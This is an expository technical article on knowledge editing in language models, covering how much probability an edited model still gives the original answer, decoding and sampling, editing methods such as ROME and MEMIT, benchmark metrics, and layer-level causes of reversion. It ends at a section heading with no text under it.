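# Residual probability of the original answer after a knowledge edit, and its return under sampling

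## Knowledge edits and how a model chooses its words

Knowledge editing changes a trained language model so that it gives a new answer to a particular factual question, without retraining it from scratch and, ideally, without changing its other answers. The usual reason is that facts go out of date after training ends. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) worked with a small question-answering model, T5-small, that answered "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with Theresa May. Their editing method took that question and the desired answer, Boris Johnson, and adjusted some of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The edited model answered Boris Johnson both to that question and to "Who is the UK PM?", a wording the method had not been given.

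Theresa May is the *original answer* here and Boris Johnson the *new answer*. The *edit prompt* is the exact wording used in the edit. A language model computes a probability for every possible continuation of a text, but a single output shows only one continuation. An edit that makes Johnson the most probable answer usually leaves May with some probability, so the system can still output May if it picks its words partly at random, as deployed chat systems usually do.

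Researchers commonly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, as Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) do in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The edit above keeps the subject (the United Kingdom) and the relation (has as prime minister) and changes the object. Such edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that their model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the same statement in reverse, so changing both takes two edits. Likewise, an edit about who leads the UK may not change the model's answer about which office Theresa May holds.

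### From logits to words

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. At each position the network outputs one real number per token, the token's *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token keeps a strictly positive probability, as Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. An edit can make "Theresa" much less likely, but no finite change to the logits can reduce its probability to zero.

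*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0. Suppose these are the logits of "Boris", "Theresa" and "David" after the edit. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which gives probabilities of roughly 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. "Boris" is clearly the most likely token, but "Theresa" still has about a quarter of the probability.

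Most answers run to more than one token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

If "Theresa" has probability 0.26 and "May" follows it with probability 0.95, then "Theresa May" has probability 0.26 × 0.95, or about 0.25. Once a model has written the first token of a name, the rest is often nearly certain, because the model conditions each new token on those it has already written.

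The softmax yields a distribution, and something still has to pick a token from it. That step is *decoding*. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_v P(v \mid x)$$

In the toy example it returns "Boris" every time, and it would do the same if "Boris" led "Theresa" by 0.49 to 0.48.

Temperature sampling draws the next token at random, after dividing every logit by a positive number $T$, the temperature:

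$$P_T(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the three probabilities are unchanged. At $T = 0.5$ they sharpen to 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, and at $T = 2$ they flatten to 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling, comes from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It keeps only the smallest set of tokens $V^{(p)}$ whose total probability reaches a threshold $p$, discards the rest, and rescales what is left so that it sums to one:

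$$P'(v \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(v \mid x)}{\sum_{u \in V^{(p)}} P(u \mid x)} & \text{if } v \in V^{(p)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $p = 0.9$, "Boris" alone falls short of the threshold, so "Theresa" is kept too. "David" is dropped, and the probabilities of the remaining two become 0.73 and 0.27. With $p = 0.7$, only "Boris" remains. Unlike temperature, nucleus sampling can remove the original answer completely, but if the answer is kept, its probability rises slightly. Systems often use both, applying temperature first.

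A system may sample even if greedy decoding returns the new answer because, as Holtzman and colleagues found, decoding for maximum probability makes long passages bland and repetitive, often to the point of endless loops. Sampling from the full distribution can produce nonsense, since tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together have a substantial probability at each step. Nucleus sampling was designed to cut off that tail. Holtzman and colleagues were concerned with open-ended text such as stories, and they treat tasks where the input largely fixes the output, such as translation, as a different case. A question about a prime minister looks more like translation, but a system that samples to keep its prose readable will normally sample the facts in that prose as well. Aboulalaâ calls nucleus sampling the default in the conversational systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google,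 though he gives no source.

### The families of editors

**Fine-tuning** continues ordinary training on the new fact, using gradient descent to adjust the weights and make the new answer more probable. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports that plain fine-tuning often damages unrelated knowledge. Many variants therefore limit how far the weights may move.

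**Hypernetworks** are networks that predict the parameters of another network. KnowledgeEditor, from *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021), predicts a shift to add to the existing weights. MEND, the method behind the prime minister example, transforms the gradient that fine-tuning would use into a better-targeted update. For a single example, this gradient factors into two vectors, which keeps the editing networks small enough to train for models with more than ten billion parameters.

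**Locate-then-edit** methods look for the weights that hold a fact, then rewrite them. Meng and colleagues corrupted GPT-2 XL's internal representation of a sentence's subject, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones recovered the right answer. The states with the strongest effect were in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Their editing method, ROME, treats one matrix in such a block as a lookup table, with a vector for the subject as the key and a vector for the fact as the value. It inserts the new pair by solving a least-squares problem that changes the other entries as little as possible.

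MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) present in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the weight change $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$ chosen so that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, where the columns of $K_0$ are the keys of facts to preserve. In theory, this leaves those facts exactly as they were. In practice, the eigenvalues used to build $P$ are rarely exactly zero, so the method treats any below 0.01 as zero. According to *BetaEdit* (2026), this kind of approximation disturbs preserved knowledge more as edits accumulate, often more than MEMIT does.

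**In-context editing** leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, before the question. One such method, IKE, also supplies demonstrations. According to *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), some demonstrations state the new fact, some rephrase it, and some show a similar fact that should stay the same. The original answer remains fully in the weights, and only the context can make that answer less likely.

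Some methods fit none of these families. GRACE and WISE, for instance, add new parameters or memory modules and preserve the original weights.

### The two standard test sets

Researchers mostly test editors on zsRE and CounterFact, and *MetaKE* (2026) still uses both. Levy, Seo and colleagues created zsRE in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) to extract facts from text by asking questions about it, not to test editing. They paid crowd workers to write question templates such as "Who did x marry?", which produced 1,192 templates for 120 relations and more than 30 million examples. Editing researchers use a small subset, typically 10,000 records, each with a question and its answer, a paraphrase of the question, and an unrelated question that the edit should not affect.

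Meng and colleagues built CounterFact because they thought zsRE was too easy. Each of CounterFact's 21,919 records specifies a false fact to edit into the model, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine" (he was a physicist). The unedited model generally scores these false facts well below the true ones. A record typically includes two paraphrases, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the model should still give the old object, and three prompts for open-ended text generation.

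CounterFact suits the study of leftover probability because every record names both the old object and the new one, so researchers can measure the probability of each. However, the old object is the true one, so a model that reverts on CounterFact returns to a correct answer, whereas in practice it would usually return to an error. The old object is also not always the more probable one before the edit. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22% of the records tested.

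### Three causes of reversion

*Reversion* occurs when an edited model gives the original answer where it should give the new one. It can happen for three different reasons.

An edit may hold for the prompt used to make it but fail when the prompt is worded differently. Meng and colleagues made the Pierre Curie edit in GPT-2 XL with several editing methods and compared the text the model generated. With MEND, the text for one prompt described Curie's expertise as "in the field of medicine", while the text for another described him working with the physicist Henri Becquerel and discovering the neutron. With a constrained form of fine-tuning, he developed vaccines in one passage and discovered radium in the next.

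The second cause is **a random draw**. The prompt and the weights stay the same, and the sampler happens to pick the original answer. This can easily happen in the toy example, where "Theresa" has a probability of 0.26 at the first token. Running the same prompt again may well give "Boris". A researcher can isolate this cause, which is the main subject of what follows, by holding everything else fixed and drawing many times.

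Further edits or further training can undo an edit that once worked. Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3 and then tested them all. On zsRE, ROME's success rate was 2% and AlphaEdit's was 94%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used stricter scoring and found an average success rate of about 10% after only 1,000 edits. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examines the effect of later fine-tuning. Success rates like these don't measure how often the old answer returns, because a model damaged by thousands of edits may produce gibberish instead.

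The causes can also combine. A new wording of the prompt may restore some of the original answer's probability without making it the most likely answer, and a random draw can then select it.

### What editing tests measure

Most tests of knowledge edits would miss cases where random sampling brings back the original answer. They tend to check either whether the new answer is the model's top choice, as Mitchell and colleagues do, or whether it is more probable than the original answer, which is the CounterFact criterion. Mitchell and colleagues also stopped training their fine-tuning baseline once greedy decoding returned the new answer, or after 100 steps. The MEMIT paper describes language models as generating text by repeated sampling, but calls an edit "effective" once the new answer is more probable than the old one. Meng and colleagues call this standard superficial, but their additional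 requirements cover paraphrases, unrelated facts and fluency, not how much probability the old answer keeps.

Recent work has made the tests more realistic in other respects. Many earlier evaluations used *teacher forcing*, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks each next prediction. A model that would have opened with "Theresa" still gets credit for predicting "Johnson" after the tester has supplied "Boris". Yang and colleagues let the model continue from its own words and changed the prompt format, the stopping rule and the scoring. With these changes, average success on their question set fell from about 96% to 39%. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also includes, as a core metric, how well a model performs when it continues from its own output.

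A model can continue from its own words without sampling them. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, which they say follows earlier research. The toy edit, with logits of 3 for "Boris" and 2 for "Theresa", is a complete success under both greedy decoding and the CounterFact comparison, because "Boris" outranks "Theresa" and greedy decoding returns it on every run. However, a system sampling at temperature 1 would begin with "Theresa" about one time in four.

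## Measuring the probability left on the original answer

The toy edit passes the usual tests with "Theresa" still at 0.26 because those tests never report that number. It is the edit's *residual probability*: the probability that the edited model still gives the original answer on a stated prompt. Write $p_{\text{old}}$ for it, and $p_{\text{new}}$ for the probability of the new answer on the same prompt. Papers more often report how far the new answer leads, which one can express as a difference (the *probability margin*, $m$) or as the logarithm of a ratio (the *log-odds margin*, $\ell$):

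$$m = p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}, \qquad \ell = \ln \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

In the toy example, $m$ is about 0.45 and $\ell$ is exactly 1. When both answers are single tokens, $\ell$ is the difference between their logits, because the softmax denominator cancels.

### Which answer leads, and by how much

The CounterFact criterion, that the new answer should be more probable than the old one, gives rise to two scores. For $N$ edits, Meng and colleagues define an Efficacy Score (ES) and an Efficacy Magnitude (EM):

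$$\text{ES} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[p_{\text{new},i} > p_{\text{old},i}\right], \qquad \text{EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(p_{\text{new},i} - p_{\text{old},i}\right)$$

The Paraphrase Score and Paraphrase Magnitude apply the same formulas to reworded prompts. The inequality is reversed for neighbouring subjects, which the edit should leave alone. A high probability for the old object is correct for these subjects, so it doesn't count as residual.

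The Efficacy Score depends only on whether the new answer is more probable than the original, so an edit that leaves them at 0.49 and 0.48 scores the same as one that leaves them at 0.99 and 0.001. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) still uses this criterion to count CounterFact edits as successful.

The Efficacy Magnitude is the average probability margin, and it puts a ceiling on the residual. Suppose the two answers exclude each other, and let $q$ be the probability of everything else the model might say. The three probabilities sum to one. Replacing $p_{\text{new}}$ with $p_{\text{old}} + m$ gives

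$$2p_{\text{old}} + m + q = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\text{old}} = \frac{1 - m - q}{2} \le \frac{1-m}{2}$$

For the toy edit, the upper bound is 0.28 and the true residual is 0.26. The difference is half the probability assigned to David. The inequality also holds for averages, so an average Efficacy Magnitude of 0.9 means the average residual is at most 0.05. An Efficacy Score of 100% guarantees only that each residual is below 0.5.

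This is only an upper bound. A margin of 0.4 could mean that the new answer has probability 0.7 and the original 0.3, or that the new answer has 0.4 and the original 0, with some third answer at 0.6. The average can also hide a few bad edits. If nine edits in ten put all the probability on the new answer and the tenth leaves the two answers tied at 0.5, the Efficacy Magnitude is 0.9 and the average residual is 0.05, but a system sampling at temperature 1 will give the original answer half the time on that tenth edit.

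The log-odds margin gives a similar ceiling, $p_{\text{old}} \le 1/(1+e^{\ell})$, and is the better measure when the residual is small. If the new answer has probability 0.99, reducing the old answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 barely changes the probability margin, from 0.98 to 0.9899, but doubles the log-odds margin, from 4.6 to 9.2. In a system that answers the same question thousands of times, this reduction makes reversions rare instead of regular.

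### Answers of more than one token

All of this assumes that $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are ordinary probabilities of whole answers. The formulas in the ROME paper read that way, but practice seems to differ. When Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, write out the convention that ROME and MEMIT established, they divide each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens before comparing. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) likewise describes the widely used test as a comparison of average cross-entropy per token. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, the quantity compared is then equivalent to

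$$\bar{p}(y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right) = P(y \mid x)^{1/n}$$

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. "Theresa May" has a probability of about 0.25 in the toy example, but its geometric mean is 0.50. If "Johnson" follows "Boris" with probability 0.99, "Boris Johnson" goes from 0.70 to 0.84. The two averaged figures add up to 1.33, which is impossible for the probabilities of two exclusive events. A magnitude computed from such figures therefore doesn't obey the bound, which is exact only when both answers are single tokens.

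Averaging over tokens can even change which answer scores higher. Suppose the original answer is one token with probability 0.4, and the new answer is three tokens, the first with probability 0.3 and the other two practically certain. The new answer's geometric mean is 0.67, so the edit counts as a success. Greedy decoding still returns the original answer, and sampling returns it in 40% of draws, compared with 30% for the new one. The bound, computed from the averaged margin of 0.27, would put the residual at no more than 0.365, which is below its actual value of 0.4.

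Length normalisation is useful for ranking answers by plausibility. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another factor below one, so without normalisation a long answer tends to rank below a short one just because it is longer. But a sampler draws every token in turn, so the probability of sampling the whole answer is the unnormalised product of the token probabilities.

### Measuring the original answer itself

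The most direct measure is the probability of the original answer alone, without comparing it to that of the new answer. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the Original Answer Probability, $P(\text{ori} \mid \text{prompt})$, in its EVOKE benchmark. On the edit prompt, this would be exactly the residual probability, but the paper reports it for questions that take a further step of reasoning. After an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft instead of Bill Gates, one such question asks which college the founder of Microsoft attended. The "original answer" is then Gates's college, and its probability shows whether a consequence of the old fact survives. For the edit prompt and its paraphrases, the benchmark uses the share of cases in which the new answer is more probable than the original.

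Their results also show that a low residual should be read alongside the probability before the edit and the probabilities of other answers. Unedited GPT-J gave the original answers to these multi-step questions an average probability of only 12.6%, so even a perfect edit had little to remove. After editing with ROME, that average fell to 3.7%, but the correct answer had risen only to 18%. The edit target itself, a wrong answer to these questions (such as "Steve Jobs" for the name of a college), had 41%.

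Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, look for reversion by putting text about the original answer in front of the edit prompt. The added text is a short Wikipedia summary of that answer, its name repeated several times, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the edited model's output on the $i$-th of $N$ such prompts, and $y_{\text{old},i}$ the original answer. With $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ measured on these longer prompts, the two rates they report are

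$$\text{OM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_{\text{old},i}\right], \qquad \text{OP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[p_{\text{old},i} > p_{\text{new},i}\right]$$

OM is the share of prompts on which the model outputs the original answer. OP is the share on which the original answer is more probable than the new one. OP doesn't measure how probable the original answer is, so an OP of 70% could occur with residual probabilities of 0.9 or 0.01. It is equivalent to one minus the Efficacy Score, measured on adversarial prompts.

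The gap between the two rates comes from prompts on which the old answer is more probable than the new one but the model outputs something else. With AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-14B, Wikipedia text and zsRE questions, OP was 90.9% and OM only 27.3%. Judging by the percentages, that test had just 22 cases. In other settings the two rates are equal. Neither rate estimates how common reversion is in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from prompts that had already led a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND to give the original answer.

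### Top-token accuracy and teacher forcing

zsRE records often come without an original answer, so researchers score the new one alone. For a new answer with tokens $o^*_1, \dots, o^*_T$, the usual score is the fraction that the model ranks first:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_v P(v \mid x, o^*_{<t}) = o^*_t\right]$$

*EAMET* (2025) applies top-1 accuracy to CounterFact as well, in place of the pairwise comparison. This is stricter because the new answer must be more probable than every alternative, not just the original answer. The original answer can still keep a large residual probability, because the new answer can rank first by a small margin. When the new answer doesn't rank first, the score is the same whether the original answer or an unrelated word does.

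The condition $o^*_{<t}$ in the formula is teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token given the target's earlier tokens. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the target answer for who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy" is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". The edited model's top choices at the five positions are "Beyoncé Jean is Toby Gad", which match the target at three positions, for a score of 0.6. When the model generates its own answer, it answers Beyoncé. Kwon and colleagues note that EasyEdit, a widely used software library, gives this kind of partial credit, while one of the scores in the ROME code requires every token to match.

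To isolate the effect, Yang and colleagues edited Llama-3-8b on 3,000 questions and varied only whether the model continued from the correct tokens or from its own. They ran this comparison twice, once with only the question as the prompt and once with task instructions before it. FT-M in the table is a form of fine-tuning.

| Method | Bare question, teacher forcing | Bare question, own tokens | With instructions, teacher forcing | With instructions, own tokens |
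|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.800 |
| ROME | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.851 |
| MEMIT | 0.965 | 0.929 | 0.907 | 0.786 |
| GRACE | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.412 | 0.036 |
| WISE | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.838 | 0.592 |

Teacher forcing makes little difference when the prompt uses the exact wording of the edit, except for WISE. When the prompt also includes instructions, teacher forcing inflates the scores by 8 to 38 percentage points, probably because a model that gets the first token right usually completes the name, and it is less likely to get that token right on an unfamiliar prompt.

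Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most serious flaw in earlier evaluations, partly because it also fixes the length of the output. In several of their tests, which cut the output at the length of the correct answer, length mattered more than the supplied tokens. When the model instead received a bare question and generated text until a natural stopping point, a language model acting as judge marked far fewer answers correct. ROME fell from 0.954 to 0.478 and FT-M from 1.000 to 0.202. Some outputs repeated the right name over and over. One named the boxer Mary Kom, as the edit required, and then added an irrelevant remark about the Olympics. These are real failures but not reversions to the original answer, and a binary verdict of right or wrong doesn't separate the two. The overall drop from 96% to 39% that Yang and colleagues report therefore doesn't measure how often old answers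 come back.

The error comes from scoring each position separately and then averaging, which lets an easy second token make up for a missed first one. Supplying the earlier tokens does not cause the error. Computing the probability of "Boris Johnson" also requires feeding the model "Boris" and reading off the probability of "Johnson", but the result is correct because that probability is multiplied by the low probability of "Boris".

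### Searching generated text

Newer benchmarks such as MQuAKE and RippleEdits have the model generate a fixed number of tokens, then search the text for the new answer or one of its aliases. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) compares this method with the other two on the same edits. The researchers used 2,048 CounterFact records, edited GPT-J in batches of 16 facts, and generated 20 tokens per prompt. Two of their editors leave the weights unchanged. One puts all the new facts in the prompt, and the other retrieves only the four most relevant. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

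| Editor | Likelihood comparison | Top-token accuracy | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.866 | 0.312 | 0.462 |
| Retrieved facts in prompt | 0.800 | 0.365 | 0.505 |
| All facts in prompt | 0.794 | 0.391 | 0.511 |
| LoRA | 0.688 | 0.356 | 0.442 |
| No edit | 0.614 | 0.095 | 0.200 |

MEMIT comes first by likelihood comparison and last of the four editors by top-token accuracy. By text search it beats only LoRA.

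The last row's score of 0.614, for GPT-J without any edit, probably pools all of CounterFact's prompts, including those about neighbouring subjects, where the old object is correct and unedited GPT-J preferred it 83% of the time. It therefore probably doesn't mean that GPT-J already preferred the false answer most of the time. Meng and colleagues found that preference on only 16.3% of edit prompts and 18.6% of paraphrases. Weighting their figures by the usual one edit prompt, two paraphrases and ten neighbouring prompts gives 68%, which is at least close to the score Pohl and colleagues reported.

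If so, MEMIT's fall from 0.866 to 0.312 doesn't measure only failed edits. Unedited GPT-J scores 0.095 on top-token accuracy, which suggests that on most CounterFact prompts its most likely next token belongs to neither answer. A prompt such as "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" can continue in many ways that don't name a city. Much of the gap between the columns is probably due to $q$, the third share of probability, which goes to neither answer, rather than to the original answer coming back.

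Text search produced a false match on that same prompt. The model wrote about De Gasperi's career in the Italian Parliament and later wrote that he was born in Rome. The search found "Rome" and counted it as a correct answer about where he worked. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand, most of them chosen because a match appeared only late in the text, and found more false matches as the text got longer. Missed answers were fairly rare once the model had written at least ten tokens.

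Researchers could count reversions directly by searching for the original answer in the same way. The share of sampled outputs that contain it estimates the chance of reversion under the system's actual settings, however the model phrases the reversion. A single greedy output gives only a yes or no. But sampling is imprecise for small residuals, because even if none of 100 draws contains the original answer, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. False matches are a worse problem here than for the new answer. For example, "Boris Johnson, who succeeded Theresa May" contains the old name but is not a reversion.

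### Deciding what counts as the original answer

All of these measures require choosing which strings count as the original answer. The simplest choice is its first token. Xie and colleagues tracked only the first token of longer answers inside the model in the unlearning part of their study, where training suppresses a fact without installing a replacement. The first token's probability is never lower than the whole answer's, and the two are close for a distinctive name. For a common first name, the first token's probability can greatly overestimate the whole answer's, since "Theresa" might lead to someone other than May.

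Comparing first tokens doesn't work when both answers start with the same one. If an edit changes "New York" to "New Orleans", the first-token margin is zero however well the edit worked, because both first tokens are "New". The comparison has to start where the answers diverge. The probability of the shared part then cancels out of the log-odds margin, but it still scales the probability margin. If the model writes "New" only half the time, the probability margin between the two cities cannot exceed 0.5.

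Aliases cause the opposite error. A model that reverts might write "Theresa May", "Mrs May" or "the Conservative leader Theresa May", so measuring only the probability of the first string underestimates the residual. The full residual is the sum over all wordings that express the old answer, counting each output once. The benchmarks MQuAKE and RippleEdits list aliases for the new answer to each test question, but according to Pohl and colleagues they don't give the original answer, so they are little help in finding these wordings.

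CounterFact records the true object as the old answer, but the unedited model may have given a different one. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports results for both the recorded object and the model's own top prediction. For GPT-2 XL after MEMIT edits, the recorded object was more probable than the new one in 7.2% of cases, while the model's top prediction matched its pre-edit prediction in 14.4%. Some of those unchanged predictions were probably neither of the two recorded answers, so a measurement restricted to that pair would have missed them. It is safer to record the unedited model's top prediction first and then track that answer.

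## Why an edit lowers the original answer without removing it

Most editing methods train a model toward the new answer and leave the original answer out of the training objective. The original answer loses probability only because the new one gains it, and training lowers it less strongly as the edit succeeds.

### What the editing loss rewards

The usual training loss is minus the log-probability of the new answer. For a one-token answer, writing out the softmax gives

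$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p_{\text{new}} = -z_{\text{new}} + \ln \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The original answer appears only inside the sum, along with every other token in the vocabulary. If the new answer has probability 0.9, the loss is about 0.105, whether "Theresa" holds all of the remaining 0.1 or thousands of tokens share it.

The derivative with respect to each logit shows how hard training pushes on it:

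$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{\text{new}}} = -(1 - p_{\text{new}}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{\text{old}}} = p_{\text{old}}$$

Gradient descent raises the new answer's logit and lowers the original's in proportion to the original's current probability. If the original answer starts with a probability of 0.60, the initial downward push on its logit is 0.60. By the time its probability has fallen to 0.006, the push is a hundred times weaker. The push never reaches zero, but in practice training stops long before the remainder makes a difference.

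ROME's objective has the same property. Before changing any weights, Meng and colleagues search for a vector $z$ that produces the new answer when it replaces the output of one feed-forward block at the subject's last token. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\ln P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $o^*$ is the new answer, $p$ is the edit prompt, and the $x_j$ are short random texts placed before it so that the edit holds in varied contexts. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, penalises changes to the model's predictions after "{subject} is a", to preserve the subject's general character. This term may also protect the original answer. In the Pierre Curie edit, it helps keep "physicist" as a likely continuation of "Pierre Curie is a", which may make the model more likely to predict physics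 as his area of work.

The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss reaches 0.05. The penalty cannot be negative, so a search that stops early has brought the new answer to an average probability of at least $e^{-0.05}$, or 0.951 (a geometric mean over the random prefixes). That leaves a probability of up to 0.049 for all other outputs. The fine-tuning baseline in the same paper stops at a loss of 0.03, which corresponds to a probability of 0.970, and neither stopping rule includes a test of the original answer's probability.

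### How much the original answer keeps if only one logit moves

The simplest possible edit raises the new answer's logit and leaves every other logit alone. The other answers then keep the same proportions among themselves and share whatever probability the new answer leaves. Writing $p'$ for probabilities after the edit,

$$p'_{\text{old}} = p_{\text{old}} \times \frac{1 - p'_{\text{new}}}{1 - p_{\text{new}}}$$

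Suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.60 before the edit and the new answer has 0.01. If the edit raises only the new answer's logit, bringing its probability to 0.90, the original answer keeps 0.60 × 0.10 / 0.99, or 0.061. The residual would be 0.030 at ROME's early-stopping threshold of 0.951, and 0.006 if the new answer reached 0.99. Each further tenfold reduction in the residual requires raising the new answer's logit by about another 2.3.

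If gradient descent could adjust the logits directly, the original answer's probability would fall further, because its own logit would drop as well. Suppose the steps are small and the remaining 0.39 of probability is spread thinly over many tokens, whose logits barely move. The original answer would then be at about 0.017 instead of 0.061 when the new answer reached 0.90.

Real edits do neither of these things. They change weights, the weights change hidden states, and the hidden states change all the logits together. Leaving aside normalisation, a token's logit is the dot product of the final hidden state $h$ with an output vector $w$ for that token. An edit that shifts the hidden state by $\Delta h$ therefore changes the log-odds margin between two one-token answers by

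$$\Delta \ell = (w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}}) \cdot \Delta h$$

Two cities, or two languages, are likely to have similar output vectors, so a shift that promotes one may partly promote the other. The original answer would then keep more probability than the one-logit formula predicts. It would keep less if the shift also removed the part of the hidden state that promoted the original answer. The formula is a reference point, but the actual residual has to be measured.

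### Other routes to the original answer

ROME does overwrite something. After finding the target vector $v_*$, it changes one matrix $W$ so that the subject's key $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The vector $\Lambda$ is proportional to $v_* - Wk_*$, so the update subtracts the old output for this key as it adds the new one, but only in a single layer. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store a fact equally well. That conjecture does not specify how many of them already do. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) presents the hypothesis that edited knowledge is mainly in the modified layer, while knowledge from pretraining, which appeared in many different wordings, is spread over several layers.

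An earlier account divides recall into stages and suggests where the old answer might survive. In *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 10,000 prompts through an unedited LLaMA-7B and compared the original answer with the intended new one at each layer. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state as if the computation ended there.

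In the low layers, the original answer rose in rank at the subject's last token, while the new one barely moved. Shi and colleagues call this information enrichment. In the middle layers, both answers rose sharply at the prompt's final position, which suggests that attention retrieves many candidates that fit the relation. Early in the high layers, the original answer gained probability and the new one fell. They call this second difference probability promotion. On this account, ROME and MEMIT change the enrichment stage but not the promotion stage.

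Shi and colleagues tested the idea by making 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-7B. Editing only the low layers made the new answer more probable than the old one on 98.4% of edit prompts and 80.6% of paraphrases. Editing only the high layers did much worse, at 89.8% and 56.6%. Editing both regions reached 99.8% and 85.4%, a small gain over the low layers alone. These scores don't measure how much probability the original answer keeps. Using a probe, Shi and colleagues also found that the topmost layers lower the leading answer's probability and spread it more widely, which may make it harder for any edit lower down to concentrate all the probability on one answer.

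Xie and colleagues studied the later layers of edited models. They ran each edit prompt alone and then with their added text about the original answer, and copied hidden states from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

Copying states at the subject's last token had its main effect in the earlier layers, where it lowered the new answer's probability but did not put the original answer ahead. Copying states from the later layers at the prompt's final token put the original answer ahead. Xie and colleagues used the logit lens to trace this to certain attention modules in the later layers, which raised the original answer's probability, while feed-forward blocks tended to lower it.

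They then switched off the individual attention heads that most strongly pointed to the original answer. In a Llama 3 model edited with ROME, this cut the original answer's average probability on these prompts from 57% to 36%. Across three models and two editors, the drop was 16 to 25 percentage points. The new answer regained only 3 to 14 points, so much of the probability that the original answer lost went to other answers.

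Xie and colleagues analyzed these heads with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one components ordered by size. In one head, a small set of output directions decoded to the original answer in 64% of cases and to the new answer in 5%. This contrast is partly a result of their selection method, because they had chosen the directions whose removal most reduced the original answer. Removing the top tenth of directions from the heads provides better evidence, as it lowered the original answer's final probability from 61% to 49%.

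These heads may be copying the original answer instead of recalling it. The added text either names or describes that answer, and an attention head that copies names from the prompt would produce much the same results. The unlearning experiment is less open to this objection because Xie and colleagues brought back the suppressed answers with optimised strings of tokens instead of passages about them. Removing the top tenth of directions cut the answer's probability from 54% to 29%, but they tested only 50 examples, and an optimised string can also carry hints about the answer.

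### One mask that reverses many edits

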